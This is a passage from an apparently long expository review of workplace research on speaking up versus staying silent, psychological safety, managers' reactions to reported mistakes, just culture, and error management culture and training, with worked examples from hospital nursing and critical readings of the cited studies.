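The other difficulty is that each ward reports few errors. At the average rate in Flynn's study, a 20-bed ward would report about ten medication errors a year. If learning cut that to eight, chance variation would hide the change on most wards. To have an 80 percent probability of detecting the difference within a year, a study would need about 35 wards in each group, and more than that because real wards also differ in their patients and staffing. Using auditors who find many times as many errors as staff report would make the difference easier to detect, but the study would be much more expensive.

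## Why people speak up or stay silent

The senior doctors in Jung's radiation oncology department filed few incident reports but raised problems with people who could fix them. Researchers use "voice" to mean raising a concern, an idea or a mistake with others, as these doctors did, and "silence" to mean knowingly withholding one. A nurse who mentions no errors because she noticed none is not silent in this sense, so to measure silence, researchers have to ask people what they held back, not just check who didn't speak.

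Whether someone counts as silent also depends on whom they tell. Lainidi et al. (2025), in *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, quote a 2001 definition of silence as withholding something from people "perceived to be capable of effecting change or redress". By that definition, a nurse is silent if she complains about a dangerous pump to her friends at lunch but not to anyone who could replace it.

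### Speaking up a lot and holding back a lot

How often people speak up is only weakly related to how much they hold back, even though on any one problem a person either speaks or doesn't. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled the existing studies and found a correlation of −.15 between the two.

One person can both speak up more and stay silent more than another, because some people notice more problems. Suppose one nurse notices 20 problems in a month, raises ten and keeps quiet about the other ten. Another notices two, raises one and keeps quiet about the other. The first nurse scores higher on both voice and silence.

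Sherf and colleagues explain the weak correlation between voice and silence with two motivational systems. The behavioral activation system moves people toward things they want, and the behavioral inhibition system makes them avoid threats. They argue that people speak up mainly to get something changed and stay silent mainly to protect themselves. Voice should therefore depend more on perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, and silence more on psychological safety.

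*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a research summary on the Psych Safety website, gives figures from a meta-analysis of 162 papers. Perceived impact accounted for 67 percent of the explained variation in voice, and psychological safety for 28 percent. For silence, perceived impact accounted for 11 percent and psychological safety for 85 percent. These are shares of the variation that the predictors explained together, not of all the variation between people. If the predictors explained a fifth of the variation in voice, for example, perceived impact would account for about 13 percent of the total.

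The different predictors are better evidence for two systems than the weak correlation, because the two nurses above could produce a weak correlation just by noticing different numbers of problems. *When is silence golden*, another meta-analysis, also found that psychological safety mattered a great deal for silence, while factors such as autonomy mattered more for voice.

Sherf and colleagues then surveyed employees repeatedly over six months. According to Psych Safety, voice and silence did not predict how safe or influential people felt later. Its conclusion that this rules out reverse causality is slightly too strong, because an effect could take longer to appear than the interval between surveys. A new manager might also make people feel safer and separately make them less inclined to hold back. Still, repeated surveys are much better than a single questionnaire.

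People who feel safe have less reason to stay silent, but they still need a reason to speak up. This may explain why psychological safety was only modestly related to speaking up in the studies that Frazier and colleagues pooled.

### Four acts that studies often merge

Suppose a senior doctor orders an antibiotic that a patient is allergic to, and a nurse gives it. Afterwards she could admit that she didn't check the chart, or report that the pharmacist missed the allergy too. She could also tell the doctor that his order was wrong, or suggest printing allergies on patients' wristbands. These are all ways of speaking up, but they carry different risks.

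| Act | What the speaker risks | Who else may lose by it |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting one's own mistake | Blame, discipline, a reputation for carelessness | Often nobody |
| Reporting a colleague's mistake | The colleague's friendship and help, or retaliation | The colleague, who may get the blame |
| Challenging a superior | A bad evaluation or a lost promotion | The superior, who may look incompetent |
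| Offering an idea | Looking foolish, or having to do the extra work | Whoever designed the current way of working |

If the nurse does none of these things, the next allergic patient bears the risk, without knowing it.

A team can make one of these acts easy and another hard. On a close-knit ward, a nurse may readily admit her own mistake but never report a friend's. The acts may also feel different to the speaker. According to Psych Safety's summary of a 2023 review by Morrison, people who point out problems become more anxious, while people who offer ideas feel more pride.

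Studies often combine several of these acts into one score. In *Speaking up about patient safety concerns*, Alingh, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2018) surveyed 980 nurses in Dutch hospitals. They averaged each nurse's answers to three questions: how often they speak up about things that may harm care, feel free to question people with more authority, and are afraid to ask questions when something seems wrong. On five-point scales for both measures, each extra point of psychological safety on a ward was associated with a speaking-up score 0.24 points higher. This result only just reached statistical significance.

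None of the three questions is about whether the nurse would admit her own mistakes. A nurse who often questions surgeons but hides her own wrong doses would get a high score. Lee and Dahinten's Korean survey did cover reporting one's own errors, but combined it with reporting other people's. Neither study can show whether psychological safety makes people more honest about their own mistakes or just more willing to correct others.

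### The rules people bring to work

Some people hold back even when they have nothing to confess. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees were reluctant to make even suggestions that would have helped the company. They concluded that people follow unspoken rules about when it is risky or inappropriate to speak up, and identified five:

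1. Whoever created a process will be offended if you suggest changing it.
2. Don't raise a problem or an idea until you have solid data or a solution.
3. Don't bring up problems with your boss in front of your boss's superiors.
4. Don't embarrass your boss in public, and discuss the matter in private first.
5. Pointing out problems will hurt your career.

People can follow these rules without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". A junior nurse may think it is good manners not to correct a surgeon in front of his department head.

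The rules people follow about speaking up are often sensible. For example, it is considerate to propose a new schedule to the boss in private. But someone who waits for a private moment to say that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee may speak too late to prevent it.

After the interviews, Detert and Edmondson surveyed people elsewhere to see whether they held the same beliefs. In two further studies, they developed a questionnaire and tested whether it predicted silence. It has 20 statements, four for each rule. One is that pointing out errors might well lead to lower job evaluations. People who agreed more with the statements stayed silent more often, even after the researchers accounted for personality, attitudes and working conditions.

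Knoll, Neves and colleagues note in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that Detert and Edmondson reported how reliable the whole questionnaire was, but not whether the answers formed five groups. When Knoll and colleagues used a shortened version, only three of the five rules were clearly related to an overall belief that speaking up is risky, at least among people on the same team. The evidence that such beliefs go with silence is therefore stronger than the evidence for these five in particular.

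Detert and Edmondson think people learn the rules early, from parents, teachers and sports coaches, and then apply them to every boss. But someone may agree that pointing out errors leads to bad evaluations because her current boss does rate people lower for it. Researchers would have to follow people from one job to the next to tell whether they brought such a belief with them or are accurately describing their current workplace. Knoll and colleagues knew of no longitudinal study of the rules.

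Their own survey of 696 employees on 129 teams in 67 Portuguese organizations gives some indirect evidence that people bring many of their beliefs with them to a team. About 23 percent of the variation in how strongly people believed the rules was between teams. The rest was between people on the same team, who had the same manager, although careless answers also add to the differences within a team.

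The workplace also seems to matter. Teams that rated their manager as more open believed the rules less, with a correlation of −.40. Managers may change what people believe, or people who don't believe the rules may prefer to work for open managers.

### Staying silent under a welcoming manager

Suppose a new ward manager asks at a meeting whether anyone has concerns. One nurse thinks the alarms on the new infusion pumps are confusing. But the manager chose the pumps, the nurse doesn't know how to fix the alarms, and the head of surgery is in the room. Speaking up would break most of the five rules, so she keeps quiet, probably without considering how this particular manager would react, and the manager concludes that the pumps are fine.

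The nurse never speaks up, so she never finds out that the manager would have thanked her. Her beliefs about this ward could be wrong and still last for years.

Knoll and colleagues add that people can usually state such rules when asked, but don't notice how the rules affect what they do. If so, the nurse can sincerely answer on a psychological safety survey that her manager is approachable and still say nothing about the pumps. They also suggest, but did not test, that a team whose members all believe the rules will stop discussing whether to speak up, and so lose another chance to discover that the rules are wrong.

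Among people whose managers and organizations seemed equally open, those who believed more strongly in rules about when speaking up is inappropriate reported more silence. Since everyone answered a single survey, this can't prove that believing the rules caused the silence. Someone who has just kept quiet about a problem may find it comforting to believe that speaking up would have been inappropriate.

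The nurse may also have good reason to worry about more senior leaders. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* summarizes a 2010 study in which Detert and Treviño conducted 89 interviews at a large American technology company. Employees explaining their beliefs about speaking up mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. A friendly ward manager can't promise how the head of surgery will react, and may not decide who gets promoted. What managers do after someone speaks up also matters, because others can learn from it.

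### Why programs to encourage speaking up disappoint

Researchers have often asked health workers why they don't speak up, and hospitals have run programs to try to act on the answers. Montgomery and colleagues write that these programs "are not succeeding". They say this in their introduction, and it is not a finding of their review, but research on voice and silence suggests several reasons it could be true.

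If people don't notice how the rules affect them, their stated reasons for staying silent may be incomplete. A nurse may tell researchers that she lacks the confidence or the right words, and the hospital may then teach her a phrase for questioning a doctor's order. She will know what to say, but she may still feel it is wrong to say it in front of the patient. The doctor, who wasn't trained, may react as he did before.

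Telling everyone to speak up probably won't help much. Knoll and colleagues argue that people give up well-learned beliefs only after repeatedly seeing the opposite happen. They recommend that whole teams work on their unspoken rules, because someone who learns on their own to question the rules goes back to colleagues who still follow them.

A program may also encourage one kind of speaking up while researchers measure another. The operating room staff in Ridley's study, for example, became more comfortable speaking up but didn't report significantly more errors. Learning to interrupt a surgeon may not make staff more likely to write down their own mistakes afterwards.

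### Fear or futility

People stay silent because they expect punishment, but also because they expect nothing to change. A nurse who has reported the same faulty pump three times without being punished has little reason to fear reporting it again, but if nobody has fixed the pump, she also has little reason to file another report.

Knoll and colleagues asked employees whether, in the past six weeks, they had stayed silent about problems at work because they feared the consequences or because they thought nothing would change. On a seven-point scale, the averages were almost the same, at 2.51 for fear and 2.56 for futility.

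The table shows the difference in each kind of silence associated with a one-point higher score on each scale, holding the other two scales constant.

| One extra point of | Silence from futility | Silence from fear |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's openness, as the team rated it | −0.69 | −0.40 |
| Organization's openness, as its employees rated it | −0.17 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Belief in the unspoken rules | +0.42 | +0.59 |

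Open managers were associated with less silence from both fear and futility, but the difference was larger for futility. The rules were more closely related to silence from fear, as one would expect, since they describe offended bosses and damaged careers. A manager who listens may therefore convince people that speaking up is worthwhile before they believe it is safe. The researchers had not predicted these differences, so another study should check them.

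The survey also doesn't separate the two reasons well. Answers about fear and futility correlated .66 among people on the same team, and correcting for unreliable answers would raise this to about .9. This is partly because anyone who hadn't been silent at all would score low on both. But the reasons can also occur together. If a manager has ignored one complaint and snapped at another, an employee may expect the next complaint to be both useless and unpleasant.

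These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sherf and colleagues, in which perceived impact explained little of people's silence. If futility is as common a reason as fear, perceived impact should explain more. The results may differ because general questions about silence mostly capture fearful silence. This is plausible because *When is silence golden* found that the correlations depended on which form of silence researchers measured, but that finding doesn't show how much silence in hospitals comes from futility.

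What a hospital should do depends on whether staff stay silent because they are afraid or because they think reporting is pointless. An anonymous form protects a frightened nurse, but it won't help one who thinks nobody reads the forms. Research Square, in a plain-language account of Sherf and colleagues' work, recommends that leaders tell people what happened to their ideas and explain why any were dropped. A hospital could do the same with error reports. Otherwise, staff may give up and report fewer errors each year, which would look like an improvement in safety.

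## How leaders' reactions to mistakes shape later reporting

When someone reports a mistake, colleagues see how the manager reacts. Edmondson proposed in 1996 that these reactions can start a loop that keeps a unit open about mistakes or fearful of them. She surveyed each unit only once, so she couldn't observe the loop over time.

### The loop, step by step

1. A nurse gives a patient twice the right dose of a painkiller, notices, and tells the manager.
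2. The manager reacts. She might ask how it happened, or ask in front of everyone how anybody could be so careless.
3. Colleagues who see or hear about the reaction revise what they expect if they admit a mistake themselves.
4. The next nurse who notices her own mistake acts on that expectation, and either tells the manager or keeps quiet.
5. The manager hears about the second mistake or doesn't. Her view of how safe the unit is changes, and so may her reaction next time.

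Early reactions matter a great deal in this loop, because people who stop disclosing mistakes also stop seeing reactions that could change their minds. Suppose staff disclose their mistakes unless they have seen more bad reactions than good ones. If the manager reacts badly with probability *b*, and *b* is below one half, the chance that the bad reactions ever outnumber the good ones is

chance of silence = *b* / (1 − *b*)

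A manager who snaps at one person in four would eventually silence a third of such wards, many of them with her first reaction. If she snapped at one in ten, she would silence a ninth. Two wards with equally patient managers could therefore end up with opposite climates. Real wards are less extreme, because some people report mistakes whatever happens, and managers leave. But a manager who is usually kind can still have a silent ward, and she may not know why.

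### Why punishment seems to work

Suppose staff on a ward make 100 errors a year, notice 60 and report 30. The manager then humiliates a nurse who has admitted a mistake, and staff start reporting only 10 percent of the errors they notice. They also make more errors, 120 a year, because they no longer learn from each other's mistakes. The table compares this with what happens if the manager welcomes disclosure and staff report 80 percent of the errors they notice and make 90 errors a year.

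| Ward (invented figures) | Errors made | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| After punishment | 120 | 72 | 7 |
| After a welcoming reaction | 90 | 54 | 43 |

The punitive manager's ward becomes more dangerous, but she sees reports fall by more than three quarters, so she has no reason to doubt her methods and may recommend them to others. The welcoming manager sees reports rise by over 40 percent and may have to explain this to her own boss. The Systems Thinker's *Confronting the Tension Between Learning and Performance* similarly argues that a focus on learning can appear to undermine an organization's performance, partly because the benefits arrive late.

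Punishment also changes which errors the manager hears about. If five of the original 30 reports were about injuries too obvious to hide, she will still hear about injuries like these. With a fifth more errors, there are now six of them among the seven reports she receives. Nearly every mistake she knows of has hurt somebody, which makes her staff look careless and strictness seem necessary.

Chance can mislead a manager about the effect of her reaction. A ward that averages 2.5 reports a month will have six or more in about one month in 24 by chance. If she loses her temper after such a month, the next month will have fewer than six reports about 96 percent of the time, even if her reaction changes nothing. If she praises staff after an unusually quiet month, reports will tend to rise for the same reason.

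### The mistake and the admission

A manager can respond one way to a nurse's mistake and another way to her decision to report it, but her colleagues may see only whether she got in trouble.

Harvard Magazine retells a story about Thomas J. Watson, president of IBM, and an executive whose error of judgment had cost the company $30,000. Watson went through the mistake with him in detail. When the executive asked why Watson didn't just fire him, Watson replied that the company had just spent $30,000 educating him. Edmondson calls this the right attitude. But this version of the story leaves out whether the executive admitted the mistake or someone else discovered it. If he had hidden the loss for months, the same reply would have suggested to everyone at IBM that hiding losses was fine.

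Many hospitals have started from the belief that when something goes wrong, someone is to blame. *The Role of Psychological Safety* (2023) describes a hospital leader who, in late 1999, wanted to make care safer for young patients. Clinicians then tended to hold this belief, which made it hard for them to speak up.

Just culture is an approach that assigns blame by the type of conduct, regardless of how much harm followed. In its usual form, managers support people who make honest slips, coach people who have drifted into risky shortcuts, and discipline people who knowingly take serious and unjustified risks. It is therefore stricter than a promise never to punish anyone.

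| Case | Response to the mistake | Response to what the nurse did next |
|---|---|---|
| A slip, which she reports | Support her and fix the cause | Thank her |
| A knowing shortcut, which she reports | Find out why, then coach or, if the risk was serious and unjustified, discipline | Thank her, and count the report in her favor |
| A slip, which she conceals | Support her and fix the cause | Hold her responsible for the concealment |

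If a nurse picks up the wrong strength of a drug because two vials look alike, punishing her won't deter others from doing the same, since she didn't choose to do it. It may make them more careful for a while, but it will also give them a reason not to report their own mistakes. Moving one of the vials to another shelf would do more to prevent the error.

The second nurse is supposed to scan every patient's wristband before giving a drug. The scanner is slow, so on busy nights she skips the scan, and one night she gives a drug to the wrong patient. Punishing her could work, because she chose to skip the scan and can choose differently next time. But if the hospital learns of skipped scans only when someone confesses, the staff will see that only honest nurses get punished. A manager can reduce this problem by checking everyone's scanner records, so that a nurse's chance of being disciplined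 depends less on her honesty.

Those records may show that the whole ward skips scans. Suppose ten nurses each skip 100 scans a year, and one skipped scan in 1,000 leads to a mix-up. On average, one of the ten will give a drug to the wrong patient each year, even though that nurse behaved just like the other nine. Just culture requires the manager to treat all ten alike, which is hard when only one has an injured patient. If everyone takes the same shortcut, the hospital should probably replace the scanner before disciplining anyone.

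The third nurse makes the same slip as the first, but writes the correct dose in the chart instead of the one she gave. Her patient becomes drowsy, and the doctors lose an hour looking for another cause. She deserves no blame for the slip, but she chose to falsify the chart, which put the patient at further risk. Punishing her for that needn't discourage honest reports, as long as her colleagues know why she was punished.

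Confidentiality may prevent a hospital from explaining a nurse's dismissal to her colleagues, who may know only that she made a drug error and lost her job. Late confessions are also difficult to handle. If a nurse hides an error on Monday and admits it on Wednesday, and her manager treats her as harshly as if she had been caught, others who have hidden errors have a good reason to keep hiding them. The manager should therefore be more lenient with her than with someone who never came forward.

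Another weakness of just culture is that managers classify the conduct when they already know how badly things turned out. A nurse deciding whether to report a mistake has to guess whether her manager will call it a slip or recklessness. If she thinks either is possible, the distinction gives her little protection.

### Inviting comments and appreciating them

People on the same team can expect different reactions from the same leader. In *Making it safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) studied this in 23 U.S. and Canadian neonatal intensive care units, which care for premature and seriously ill babies. They surveyed 1,440 staff and analyzed answers from 100 physicians, 998 nurses and 131 respiratory therapists.

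Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) used the term "leader inclusiveness" for what leaders say and do to invite other people's contributions and show that they appreciate them. They argued that leaders need to do both. A therapist who is used to not being asked will stay quiet unless someone invites her to comment. If she does comment and gets a cold response, the invitation will soon stop working.

The leaders in this study were the physicians in charge. Nurses and therapists rated them on three statements, including one about whether physicians ask for input from other professions. The researchers left out physicians' ratings of themselves because leaders may think they are inclusive when others don't.

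Physicians felt psychologically safer than nurses, who felt safer than respiratory therapists. The differences were small, with a correlation of only .14 between being a physician and psychological safety. Leaders' inclusiveness seemed to matter more. Each extra point of inclusiveness on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.53 points more psychological safety, and differences in inclusiveness accounted for 55 percent of the variation between units.

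Nembhard and Edmondson also report that the gap between physicians and other staff was narrower where leaders were more inclusive, but the evidence for this is limited. The published analysis treated almost every unit's inclusiveness score as a separate category, so its significance test mainly shows that the gap varied between units, not that it narrowed steadily as inclusiveness rose. With only about four physicians per unit, the size of the gap in any one unit is also uncertain.

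These correlations all come from a single survey, so the nurses' moods may inflate them, and cause and effect could be reversed. Physicians may find it easier to ask for comments on units where people already speak freely.

Only 46 percent of the staff contacted responded, and Nembhard and Edmondson worry that those who felt unsafe stayed away. Suppose half of a unit's staff would score it 6 for psychological safety and the other half 3, so the true average is 4.5. If 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second respond, the survey average is 5.

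### Leaders who share criticism of themselves

In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2021) used an experiment to test whether a leader's behavior changes how safe people feel. They compared asking the team for feedback with telling the team about criticism the leader had already received.

Chief executives who sought more feedback had top management teams that board members rated as psychologically safer, and so did those who shared more criticism of themselves. These findings are correlational, so safe teams may have made it easier for the executives to be open.

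In the second study, a field experiment, Coutifaris and Grant randomly assigned leaders to seek feedback or to share it. A year later, sharing had increased teams' psychological safety, while seeking had produced no significant effect. Because the assignment was random, the benefit of sharing can't be explained by leaders sharing more when their teams are already safe. This makes the experiment the best causal evidence among the studies in this section. The evidence that sharing works better than seeking is weaker, because one effect can be significant and the other not, even when the difference between them is small.

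Two years after the experiment, the researchers interviewed leaders and employees to find out why the effects differed. Leaders who asked for feedback had sometimes become defensive or failed to act on it. According to a summary of *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* on the Psych Safety website, their requests lost credibility once employees noticed that nothing changed. Leaders who shared criticism had publicly committed to continuing, and employees responded with franker comments of their own.

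This fits the idea that a leader's reaction matters more than the invitation. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that an insincere invitation can "close the door even more powerfully than out-and-out authoritarianism". Sharing criticism also lets employees see how a leader takes bad news before they have to deliver any. But the interviews came after the results, and people asked to explain a known outcome usually find an explanation.

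Coutifaris and Grant found that leaders didn't damage their reputations by sharing criticism they had received, though many leaders worry that admitting faults will make them look incompetent. For example, a head nurse might tell her staff that her boss thinks she answers incident reports too slowly. Coutifaris and Grant did not test in this experiment whether her staff would then report more drug errors. She may also risk less than a junior nurse who admits to giving the wrong dose.

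### Keeping one's word about safety

Researchers can measure reporting more directly with nurses' injuries, because nurses can say how many they had and how many they reported. In *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues (2013) surveyed 658 nurses at four hospitals in the American Midwest three times, six months apart. The nurses listed injuries such as needlesticks and said which ones they had reported to the hospital. On average, nurses in the first survey had reported 69 percent of their injuries.

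The study measured behavioral integrity, the match between what a leader says and does. One survey statement was that the head nurse "delivers the consequences he or she describes" regarding safety. A head nurse who stresses safety but praises people for skipping checks on a busy night would score low. Nurses also reported how often they bypassed safety procedures that slowed them down, as the nurse who skipped the wristband scan did.

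The researchers expected integrity to make nurses follow safety procedures more closely and feel safer telling their head nurse about problems. Both effects should reduce injuries and increase the share that are reported. This is close to what just culture aims for, since a nurse who knows which conduct her manager will punish has less to fear when she reports anything else.

Nurses who rated their head nurse's integrity higher felt psychologically safer six months later (a correlation of .31). Those who felt safer in the first survey reported a larger share of their injuries in the second (.39). A nurse who scored about one point above average on the five-point psychological safety scale would be expected to report about 12 percentage points more of her injuries.

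These results are still correlations, because head nurses were not randomly assigned to keep their word. But repeated surveys give some idea of which change came first. The table compares the correlations in both directions, from the first survey to the second and from the second to the third.

| Outcome | Psychological safety and the outcome six months later | Outcome and psychological safety six months later |
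|---|---|---|
| Share of injuries reported | .39 and .49 | .15 and .09 |
| Number of injuries | −.16 and −.18 | −.20 and −.25 |

The correlations with reporting are much stronger in the first column, as you would expect if feeling safe makes nurses more willing to report. The correlations with the number of injuries are slightly stronger in the second column. Perhaps nurses who get hurt conclude that their head nurse doesn't care about safety, or perhaps dangerous wards cause both the injuries and the distrust. This comparison is rough because it ignores how stable each measure is over time, but it supports the claim about reporting better than it supports the claim about preventing injuries.

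Halbesleben and colleagues formally tested the reverse direction and found that it fitted the data badly. That test is hard to accept as published. They describe the reverse model as a baseline model with extra links, so it should fit at least as well as the baseline, but in their results for reporting the measure of misfit rose from about 225 to 529. Corrections for differences between the four hospitals could change this measure slightly, but probably not by that much.

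The estimated share of injuries reported also depends on nurses telling researchers about injuries they hid from their employer. The surveys were anonymous, which makes honest answers more likely, and one hospital's records are consistent with the survey results. Nurses there listed an average of 1.98 injuries each, while the hospital's records showed 1.33, about two thirds as many. Nurses across the four hospitals said they had reported a similar share of their injuries.

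A needlestick is easier to admit than a drug error because the nurse is the one who got hurt. Fear of the manager might matter more when a patient is harmed.

### What a nurse manager can't control

Augusto, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, searched for studies of nurse managers up to May 2026 and included 25 sources. The sources largely agree that how managers respond to questions, concerns and mistakes is central to whether nurses think speaking up is safe and worthwhile. Constructive responses encourage people to speak up again, and punitive or dismissive ones lead them to stay silent.

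The sources' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Fourteen of the sources were quantitative studies, mostly based on surveys at a single point in time, and two were conceptual or expert opinion papers. If mood inflates the correlations, many such surveys can share the same error. The review did not assess the quality of its sources, which is normal for a scoping review, since its purpose is to map what researchers have published. It includes a warning against basing recommendations on its findings, but it also recommends what leadership training should cover.

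The more useful contribution from Augusto and colleagues is a list of things that can defeat a well-meaning manager. One is workload, since a manager with too few staff may answer incident reports late or not at all. A nurse who gets no answer can't tell whether her manager is angry, indifferent or just busy. The list also includes hierarchies and punitive rules that nurse managers don't set. If a ward manager thanks a nurse for admitting a wrong dose and the hospital suspends her the following week, her colleagues will probably remember the suspension.

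## Error management culture and error management training

Reporting an error helps patients only if someone then limits the harm and changes what led to the error. If a nurse admits giving a wrong dose and the manager only thanks the nurse, the patient still needs monitoring and the two vials that look alike are still next to each other on the shelf.

Error prevention means stopping people from making errors, for example with a scanner that rejects the wrong wristband. Error management begins after someone has made an error, and means catching it early, limiting the damage and learning from it. An undo button limits the damage by letting you restore a paragraph you deleted by accident.

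Van Dyck, Frese and colleagues (2005) argue in *Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance* that organizations need both to prevent errors and to manage those that occur. Nobody can foresee every error, so an organization that only tries to prevent them has no plan for those that happen anyway. But it can't rely on catching errors alone, because some do their harm at once. Suppose the staff of a ward make 20 errors a year that would each hurt a patient if nobody caught them. If the hospital prevents half of these errors, or prevents none but staff catch half in time, ten patients get hurt. If it does both, five get hurt.

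Error prevention and error management can conflict. If managers punish errors to prevent them, colleagues may not hear about them in time to correct them. Some managers object that their company can't tolerate errors because it can't sell faulty products. Van Dyck and colleagues answer that a faulty product is a consequence of an error, not the error itself. If a worker says right away that he has set a machine wrongly, the company may have to throw away three chairs instead of 3,000.

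### What people do with errors

An error management culture is a set of shared practices for communicating about errors, detecting them early, correcting them and learning from them. Van Dyck and colleagues think communication is probably the most important of these, since people who keep quiet can learn only from their own errors. They mention an American consulting firm that throws a party whenever a project fails.

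Psychological safety concerns what people expect to happen to them if they admit a mistake, while error management culture concerns what they do with mistakes. A hospital ward manages errors badly, although it is psychologically safe, if its nurses talk freely about wrong doses but nobody moves the vials that get mixed up. A bank whose clerks fear their boss can still detect and correct errors well if a second clerk checks every large payment and sends back the wrong ones the same day. However, the bank probably learns little about the errors its checks miss, because the clerks won't volunteer them.

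Tai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the influencing factors of patient safety competency of clinical nurses*, measured error management culture and psychological safety among 782 nurses at a hospital in Harbin, China. The correlation was .37, which suggests that the two are related but different. They measured psychological safety with a general questionnaire about feeling in control and secure with other people. Edmondson's seven statements are about a team, so using them might give a different correlation.

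Van Dyck and colleagues also measured error aversion culture, in which people cover up errors and find them stressful. Across 65 Dutch firms, its correlation with error management culture was only −.20, which was not significant. If that is about right, many people work in firms where colleagues discuss and correct errors but still dread making them.

### Dutch and German firms

For their first study, van Dyck and colleagues approached 300 Dutch companies with 100 to 500 employees, in industries from construction to insurance. At 65 of them, at least three managers returned the questionnaire. The managers rated 17 statements about how people in their company deal with errors. They also rated how far the company had achieved its most important goal in the past year and how successful it was compared with similar companies.

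For 25 of these firms, the researchers also had a survivability score from a Dutch consultancy. The score compares a firm's finances with those of firms in the same industry that did well or became insolvent.

The second study covered 47 German companies with an average of 410 employees. Its financial measure was return on assets, which is a year's profit plus interest expense, divided by the average capital invested in the company.

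The table shows how much better a firm performed, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of error management culture. A standard deviation measures how much firms typically differ. The researchers adjusted for firm size and industry in both studies, and also for the firm's age in the Dutch study and the previous year's return on assets in the German one.

| Firms | Measure of performance | Number of firms | Difference in performance |
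|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Goal achievement, rated by managers | 65 | .42 |
| Dutch | Survivability score | 25 | .51 |
| German | Goal achievement, rated by managers | 47 | .58 |
| German | Return on assets | 47 | .27 |

All four results are statistically significant. The goal ratings are the weaker evidence because the same managers rated both the culture and the success. The financial figures avoid this problem, but the Dutch survivability result is based on only 25 firms. Before adjustment, the correlation was .46, with an approximate 95 percent interval from .08 to .72, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

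The German result seems to offer better evidence about cause and effect, because some of the relationship remained after adjusting for the previous year's profits. If profitable firms were simply more relaxed about errors, that adjustment should have removed much of it. But the researchers sent out the questionnaires in the fall of 1998 and used profits for all of 1998, so a company that was having a good year might have become more relaxed about errors by the fall. Profits for 1999 would have been a better test.

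Van Dyck and colleagues calculate that a typical manufacturer could raise its return on assets from 7.7 to 10 percent by improving its error management culture by one standard deviation. This assumes that the culture causes higher profits, which neither study can show. The researchers also asked only managers, who may not know what their workers hide, and didn't measure whether firms with higher scores detected errors earlier or learned more from them.

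Interviews with 16 managers at eight of the Dutch firms give some idea of what the scores mean. Only one of the 16 knew of an explicit company approach to errors, which was to prevent them. At a retail company, workers had to stamp their work with an identification code so that managers could trace mistakes, but they left the code off. A manager at another company said he used to get angry about mistakes, but had learned that this made people afraid and that their errors then took longer to come to light.

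### Learning PowerPoint by making mistakes

Researchers can't easily assign companies to a culture at random, but they can randomly assign people to a kind of training. Error management training lets learners make errors and tells them that errors help them learn. In a typical software course, it works like this:

1. The trainer explains the basics, such as what the menus are for, but not how to solve the tasks.
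2. Learners get difficult tasks from the start, so they are almost certain to make errors.
3. The trainer tells them that errors are useful, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!"
4. When learners get stuck, the trainer repeats the slogans but doesn't give them the solution.
5. Learners then take a test, and they know that errors now count against them.

In *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, Keith and Frese (2005) tested this training on 55 students who had never used PowerPoint. The students had 30 minutes to copy printed slides as closely as they could. Eighteen followed step-by-step instructions meant to prevent errors, and the other 37 had error management training. In the test, everyone had to copy three harder slides.

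The error management groups made more mistakes while practicing. As they thought aloud, they remarked about 21 times on average that something hadn't worked, compared with about nine times in the step-by-step group. In the test, the groups did equally well on the parts that resembled the practice slides. On parts that required something new, such as a bar chart, the error management groups did better by about 0.75 standard deviations.

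This difference was significant only after Keith and Frese adjusted for the students' computer experience. The adjustment is reasonable, because the step-by-step group happened to know more of the relevant functions beforehand. But the result therefore depends partly on how well the researchers measured that experience.

Keith and Frese proposed two explanations for the benefit of error management training. One is emotion control. Learners who are told that errors are useful may get less upset when something goes wrong, and keep their attention on the task instead of on how badly they are doing. The other is metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking. An error makes learners stop, work out why a step failed, plan another and check whether it worked.

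Keith and Frese measured metacognition by recording what students said while practicing and calculating the share of remarks that showed planning, monitoring or evaluation. They measured emotion control with a questionnaire after the test. Students with error management training scored higher on both, and students who scored higher did better on the new tasks. When Keith and Frese controlled for both measures, the type of training no longer had a significant effect on performance, so the training may work by improving metacognition and emotion control.

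The evidence for emotion control is weaker than the evidence for metacognition. Students rated their own emotion control when they already knew how the test had gone, so those who had struggled may have concluded that they hadn't stayed calm. The measure of metacognition doesn't have this problem, because coders who didn't know the students' scores assessed it from recordings of the practice session.

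But another of the experiment's results fits the metacognition explanation less well. Twenty of the 37 students with error management training were also told to ask themselves questions such as "What is my problem?" They did ask more of these questions, but they didn't do significantly better in the test than the other 17. If the training works by getting people to monitor their own thinking, extra encouragement to do so should have helped. Keith and Frese suggest that the instructions were too weak or the practice too short. They may be right, but the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit because the groups were so small.

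### When the training works best

A later meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008), pooled 24 studies, with 2,183 participants, that compared error management training with another kind of training. Error management training had an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical person who received it did better than about 67 percent of the people in the comparison groups. Nearly all the studies assigned people to groups at random. Eleven of the 24 were unpublished, and including them reduces the risk that disappointing results are missing.

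The average hides large differences, though.

| Studies in which | Number of studies | Advantage of error management training |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers measured performance during training | 4 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Researchers measured performance after training | 20 | 0.56 |
| Test tasks resembled the training tasks | 13 | 0.20 |
| Test tasks required new solutions | 11 | 0.80 |
| Learners could not easily see whether an action had worked | 7 | 0.19 (not significant) |
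| Learners could easily see whether an action had worked | 17 | 0.56 |
| The comparison group followed step-by-step instructions | 16 | 0.58 |
| The comparison group explored without encouragement to make errors | 13 | 0.19 |

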